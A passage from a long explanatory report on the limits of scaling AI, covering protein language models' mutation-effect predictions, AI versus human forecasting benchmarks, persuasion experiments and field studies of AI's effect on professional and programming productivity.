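| Large | 0.99 | 0.98 | −7.5 | −6.8 | 0.7 |

The large model predicts the natural sequence best, so it has the lowest loss. But it may have memorised the amino acid at B instead of learning that the position matters. It scores a harmless mutation almost as badly as a harmful one, so a little noise can reverse their ranking.

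Across the experiments, predictions were best when a model gave a protein's original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well on proteins near that level, but larger models gave more proteins a probability above it. As the probability rose past that level, models got worse at telling which positions are sensitive. They kept getting better at ranking the 19 possible replacements at one position, although every model still ranked them poorly.

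Hou and colleagues did not train models that differed only in how confident they were, so the evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. Chance also affects the results, since five models with the same design and data but different random starting points gave noticeably different probabilities to about 10% of the proteins.

The mechanism does predict an exception for viral proteins. They are scarce in the training data, so models give them low probabilities, and larger models should still improve on them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that as models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins and by 0.232 on others. Filtering viral data out of training reduced the gain on viral proteins to 0.071 but left the gain on others almost unchanged, at 0.231. Most of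 the larger models' gain on viral proteins therefore required viral training data.

### Adding structures and related sequences

Giving a model additional information can improve its predictions where adding parameters does not. Some models also receive the protein's three-dimensional structure. Others receive related proteins from different species, which show which positions have stayed the same through evolution. *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer* points out that a model given these related proteins does not have to store the evolutionary information in its parameters.

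Hou and colleagues tested how well each kind of model identifies sensitive positions. For each model, they took the 10% of positions where it gave the original amino acid the highest probability and the 10% where it gave it the lowest, then counted how many of the 19 possible mutations at each position were harmful in experiments. A good model has high counts in the first group and low counts in the second.

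| Model | Information used | Harmful mutations where most confident | Harmful mutations where least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 8 million parameters | one sequence | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | one sequence | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| ESM3 | sequence and structure | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| ESM-IF1 | sequence and structure | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| MSA-Transformer | related sequences | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| EVE | related sequences | 12.8 | 1.6 |

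The difference between the two groups grows from 3.2 to 5.1 when ESM2 is made almost 2,000 times larger, but it reaches 11.2 with EVE, a much smaller model trained separately for each protein family. Just counting how often each amino acid appears at a position in related proteins gives an average correlation of about 0.36 with the experiments. *VenusMutHub*, a separate benchmark, found correlations of about 0.29 for the best model that used only the sequence, up to 0.36 for models that used structures, and 0.30 to 0.36 for models that used related sequences.

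Better methods can also raise the limit on performance without adding information about the protein. *Reverse Distillation* reorganises a large model's internal representation around those of smaller models in the same family, so that larger versions again consistently outperform smaller ones. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) describes a model that uses 62 times less training compute than the 650-million-parameter ESM2 model and comes within 0.01 of its correlation. Training on laboratory measurements also helps, and *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models gain more from it.

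Training on a larger number of natural sequences helps less reliably. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found that predictions improved with more data, but not steadily. The researcher's blog post *protein lms* (2026) notes that, for one protein family, a set of laboratory measurements could help as much as a decade of collecting natural sequences.

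The decline in the performance of large protein models therefore comes from the method and its inputs, not from a limit on how well anyone can predict the effects of mutations. Noise in the experiments does set such a limit, which researchers can estimate by repeating the experiments. If two runs had a correlation of 0.8, for example, a model that predicted the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with either run.

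## Forecasting tournaments against human experts

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as election results. Contestants in the study of children's lives had to work from fixed records, but these forecasters can look up anything public. Their accuracy depends on how well the events can be predicted from that information and on how well they use it. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best people. Either both are close to the limit of how predictable the events are, or AI is still improving and will surpass people.

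### The Brier score and its floor

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose the event has a chance p of happening, given all the available information. The expected score is then

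p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error from the previous section, and the second is the learning error, which is zero when f equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and more compute can't improve on it. Forecasting 80% gives 0.22, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

Nobody can observe this floor directly, because each event has only one outcome and p is unknown. Grouping similar forecasts does not reveal it either. From a good record, we can infer that the floor is probably no higher than the score achieved, but not how much lower it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. The average score is 0.21. Someone who used the available information better might have seen that half of the events had a 95% chance and the other half 45%, which would give an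 expected score of about 0.15.

In a simulated world, researchers could come much closer to measuring p. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test, *ForecastBench-Sim*, on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They propose continuing the same saved game many times with different random numbers and counting how often an event occurs. That frequency would estimate the event's probability given the complete state of the game, but forecasters see only a report about it.

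### A prediction that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people with simple automated tools. AI far outperforms people at chess, they argued, because human limits such as slow calculation matter much more in chess than in most real-world tasks. They thought that most of the remaining error in forecasting was irreducible, because the events are partly random, and that trained people were already close to the lowest achievable error. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

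A narrow AI lead would not refute them, since they allowed for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the prediction as a good test of whether AI tends to level off near the best human performance.

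### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks. The answers do not exist yet, so they cannot be in a model's training data. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records. For example, one might ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

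The researchers also put 200 questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters beat the best model of 2024 (p < 0.001), which did about as well as the median member of the public.

By October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. Extrapolating from that rate, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasts two other guesses from that time. The forecaster Nate Silver expected parity in 10 to 15 years,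 and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was less accurate than superforecasters gave p = 0.41. It was the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

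Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. An index score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, but it doesn't show how much forecasts could still improve. If every event had an 89% or 11% chance of happening, 0.097 would be about the best achievable average. If the available information fully determined every outcome, a perfect Brier score of zero would be possible.

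ForecastBench measures its trend against models' release dates, not their training compute, and the evidence on inference compute is indirect. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. The winners may also have had better software. Good research and forecasting software added 5 to 11 points to a model's score on Metaculus' scale, roughly as much as nine months of improvement in the models.

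### Old human forecasts and visible market prices

The superforecasters in the July comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the AI systems. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was strongest for teams.

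Market questions raise another difficulty, because forecasters could see a recent market price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price the forecasters had been shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

| Forecaster | Index score on market questions |
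|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeated the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Most of the baseline models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the market price, and the models would have done better by copying it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, reports that leading models add almost no information to the price and that the amount does not rise with scale. Superforecasters added much more in the one round for which their forecasts were available.

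If larger models only got better at following market prices, their scores would stop improving once they matched the market's. If the superforecasters' lead over the market price is real, the price did not reflect all the available information, so that plateau would not be the limit of how predictable the events are.

### Metaculus' professionals

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving current bots and its professional forecasters, or Pros, the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros forecast on 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, then combined each group's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

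The head-to-head score for such a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was typically 18% lower than the Pros', and −0.26 means it was 0.3% lower. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
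|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Either team could have been several points ahead, since such a high p-value does not prove that they were equal. The change since spring was also not statistically significant.

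Bots made no clear progress against the Pros in the first four seasons, and as of mid-2025 they still appeared to be well below the human level. By the next comparison, the gap had nearly closed.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The rankings are based on total points across questions, which penalises bots that miss some. The bot in 15th place in spring had the fifth-highest average but answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

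Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about 50 questions a season, support the same conclusion but are noisier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen and wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

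### A shared ceiling or a rising curve?

Daniel Reeves argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday) that AI can become only slightly better at forecasting than the best people. Reeves had helped compare prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film takings, and the markets were only slightly more accurate. Reeves thinks that most events people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Reeves expects AI to far outperform people at most other tasks.

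Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. Prediction markets on sport improved on a constant 50% forecast by only 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus' Pros. Sport is therefore a poor guide to the lowest Brier score forecasters could achieve on world events.

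Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%. The post makes three rough estimates of the possible gain, using analogies such as how far chess programs have moved ahead of people since first beating the world champion. Under these estimates, if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. Even if AI continues to improve, its forecasts for most events may remain far from certain.

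In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee and colleagues found that the average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then improved slightly to 0.264 at 210. Even perfect forecasts should be less accurate further ahead, because more can happen in between, but that uncertainty can't fully explain these results. A forecaster who knew the true probability p of each event would have an expected score of p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25, so at least 0.037 of the score at 150 turns was the models' own error. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at both 150 and 210 turns.

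Some of this error was overconfidence. When a model gave a civilisation only a 10% chance of having less than a certain amount of money, the civilisation ended up with less about half the time in the longest-range forecasts. The models could read the reports accurately, so misreading does not explain the errors. These were mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Real tournaments offer little evidence about long-range forecasting. So far, AI has matched human forecasters mostly on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Metaculus' spring questions all had answers by May 2026, and the ten-year forecasts from ForecastBench's first round will not have answers until 2034.

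**Conditional questions.** A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if a particular party wins an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones, such as whether the party will win. Experts whom Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

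Questions about causes are harder still. A bad economy might help the opposition win and also lead to a recession later, so a link between the victory and the recession does not show that one caused the other. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues can change one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's government, and play on from there, but they have run only small demonstrations so far. People have done better than AI on conditional questions, which is evidence against a general ceiling shared by both.

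Averaging several bots' forecasts cancels errors that differ between bots but not errors they share. Averaging ten equally good bots would remove 90% of their squared error relative to the true probabilities if their errors were independent, but only 18% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. In Metaculus' spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

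Combining good bots improved the forecasts slightly, which suggests that even the best single bot had some avoidable error. This result can't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible and how much comes from mistakes all the bots make, perhaps because they use similar models and read the same news. Adding dozens of weak bots made the team's forecasts worse.

People and AI can also make the same mistakes. Alexander writes that both have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and cites a summer 2026 estimate that AI had a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Professional forecasters also use AI in their research, which may make their forecasts more like the bots'. Similar scores, or even similar forecasts, are therefore weak evidence that both have reached the floor.

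Other errors look easy to correct. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple recalibration of bots' probabilities improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That equals a year's progress on ForecastBench, though the questions were different. De Neufville notes that bots cannot read some web pages, sometimes misuse probability and miss connections that other forecasters see.

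These remaining errors make it more likely that AI forecasting will keep improving than that it will stop at exactly the human level. They do not show how far it can improve, and no tournament has yet shown AI to be clearly better than the best teams of people. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but results from the next year or two will test it much more severely than those from the years when AI was behind.

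### Trading profits

Some developers say their AI systems have made large profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's founder turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The company FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%.

Such reports are hard to interpret because people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them. If the yearly returns of trading funds with no skill differed from the market's with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, about one in nine funds would beat the market by at least 25 points through luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the Kalshi result, because if every price were fair, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million would be at most 1 in 57,000.

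But even a real profit of that size does not require forecasts much more accurate than the market's. Suppose a bot finds bets that the market prices at 50% but that win 55% of the time, and stakes a tenth of its money on each. Its money typically grows by 0.5% per bet. About 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months, would turn $35 into $2 million, ignoring fees and limits on bet size. The bot's Brier score on those questions would be only 0.0025 better than the market's.

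A bot can also profit by being faster and more thorough than other traders. It can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that a skilled person could find but would not have time to look for. A profit shows that the bot forecast better than the traders it bet against, who may have been much less skilled than the best human forecasters.

Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the bot had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest. If every trader used equally accurate AI, prices would reflect its forecasts and no trader would have an advantage. Profits could therefore disappear even as forecasts continued to improve.

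## Field experiments on persuasion and work

Most of the tests so far score only a model's output. The effect of an argument or a piece of software also depends on its readers or users, so a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling laws predict technical measures, not value to users. For example, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it.

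### Single political messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested how model size affects how persuasive a short text is. They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words, arguing for positions on ten US policy issues. They asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with one of the positions. Before answering, some participants read a message by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and others read nothing.

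A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. If training text grows in step with model size, ten times the parameters require 100 times the compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.5 points. A curve that flattens at large sizes fitted the data slightly better, and on that curve a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, did not significantly outperform the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B.

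Larger models may be more persuasive in large part because they are better at completing the basic task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Adjusting for these scores weakened the link between model size and persuasion. The largest models already had full marks, so making them larger could not raise their scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so its results are only suggestive.

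### Conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a single message.

Ten times the training compute added 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had given the same post-training (all training after pretraining). It was only 0.3 points among models post-trained by their own developers, and the interval (−1.2 to 1.9) included zero. Several changes that need little or no extra pretraining had larger effects.

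| Change | Gain in persuasion, points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with about the same pretraining compute | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of 12 or more candidate replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, developers' own models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

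Matching the gain from GPT-4o's newer post-training would take about 160 times the compute, according to the fitted trend. The researchers also trained a second model to choose, from several candidate replies, the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method uses more inference compute because the model writes at least 12 replies for every one it sends.

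Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated part of this work with seven models from 2025 and 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. The video lasted under a minute, so some of the difference may come from the format. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok was the least persuasive.

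Instructing the models to use facts did not help overall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 points to 20 but lowered GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A prompt that works on one generation of models may therefore not work on the next.

Like the study above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did not vary training compute, but it helps explain what makes newer models persuasive. It covers 18,978 conversations with either human persuaders or models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against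 the AI and studying its replies.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the same message length and writing speed as the coached debaters, its lead disappeared and they were equally persuasive. Without those limits, the AI sent about 294 words within a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage in this experiment therefore came mainly from how much it could write rather than from better judgment about what to write.

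The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. People could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Giving away a few pence costs little, so this is at most a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

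Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months. Outside a paid study, a campaign would also have to get people to start a long political conversation, and more training compute would not guarantee that they do.

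### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how compute affects productivity at work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Merali randomly gave them one of 13 models or no AI. Having any model raised average grades from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. It also raised base pay per minute, which depended on speed, by 81%.

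Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, but the p-value of 0.31 implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Because compute had grown about sixfold a year, Merali attributes about 56% of the yearly saving to compute and 44% to better methods. This split is very uncertain, partly because newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods.

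Gains were smaller on tasks with many steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The time these tasks took fell by 4.8% a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 10.7% for analysis and writing. Participants had only a plain text chatbot that could not operate the spreadsheet, so the difference may be due more to the interface than to the models' abilities.

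On analysis and writing, the quality of the models' own answers rose by about half a grade for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above 6. People who used the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many could have earned more by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged.

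Human users do not always cancel the gains in quality from more compute. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali (2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) found that a tenfold increase in the model's compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Perhaps translators find it easier to recognise a good draft, though neither experiment tested this.

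### Programmers who write more code

AI tools had small effects on programming at first. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced programmers. Later tools had much larger effects.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same months and attributed about a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so it could reflect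 better models or something unrelated to AI.

Monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. That is about 1.5 times as many pull requests for each tenfold increase in spending. This figure is only a rough guide to the return to inference compute, partly because developers were switching to Claude Code from another tool.

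Reviewing the code became the slow step. The company's pull requests tripled in number, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers checked 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses many defects.

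Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

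| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

Each generation of tools increased commits further. Automatic completion alone raised them by about 40%, and all three generations together raised them by 180%. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may come from people starting new work at the same time. The researchers matched developers on earlier activity to limit this.

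The effect on app use was smaller still. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of them. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

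### A fast step followed by a slow one

Suppose a software change takes six hours to write and four to review. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up only the writing.

| Speed of writing | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Total hours | Changes completed, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
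| 100 times | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

The first tenfold speed-up more than doubles output, and the second adds only 13%. If s is the share of the original time that goes to the faster step and k is the speed-up, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.6, output can never exceed 2.5 times its original level, however good the model becomes. But speeding up review helps much more once writing is faster. Halving the review time would originally have raised output by 25%, but it raises output by 77% once writing is ten times faster.

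In the example, time saved on writing can go to reviewing. When different people do the two jobs, extra code may just wait in a queue. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. Zero means not at all, and they get 0.25. In a simple version with equal weights,

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

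where every quantity starts at 1. If human effort stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

Slow steps also make it risky to forecast gains for a whole economy from time savings on single tasks. Merali extrapolates the 8% yearly saving to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The estimate holds the mix of tasks fixed and does not account for work piling up at the next step.

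### Which limits can give way

In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed thinking about cases like these in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when the other things it needs stay the same. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the essay's comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. The essay lists five limits, and the table matches them with cases from this and earlier sections.

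| Limit | Case | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Finding out whether a changed opinion lasts takes months | Running more trials at once, or simulating them where a good simulation exists |
| Missing data | Surveys of families did not record a neighbour's help | New measurements, unless the deciding event has not happened yet |
| Chaos | Weather more than about two weeks ahead | Better measurements add a few days, and frequent correction can replace a long forecast |
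| Human constraints | Review of code, users' edits, limited attention | Automation, new habits or new rules |
| Physical law | Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement | Nothing, though a particular design may be far from the limit |

Amodei expected these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, and expected AI to get around many of them later, though not around physical law. The limits in the persuasion and work studies were mostly human, and some are easier to remove than others. Merali's participants could have kept the strong models' answers, so better training or a different working routine might remove that loss quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied eased its review bottleneck within months by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

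Other organisations may move more slowly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, but no more than 23% let it write review comments on its own. Organisations may choose to keep a person in charge, especially where a mistake could hurt someone or the law holds a person responsible. More compute does not change such a rule, although a long record of reliable AI reviews might persuade people to.

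People's time is harder to expand. A better model could help users find the few good apps among thousands of new ones, but each user still has the same number of hours to use them.
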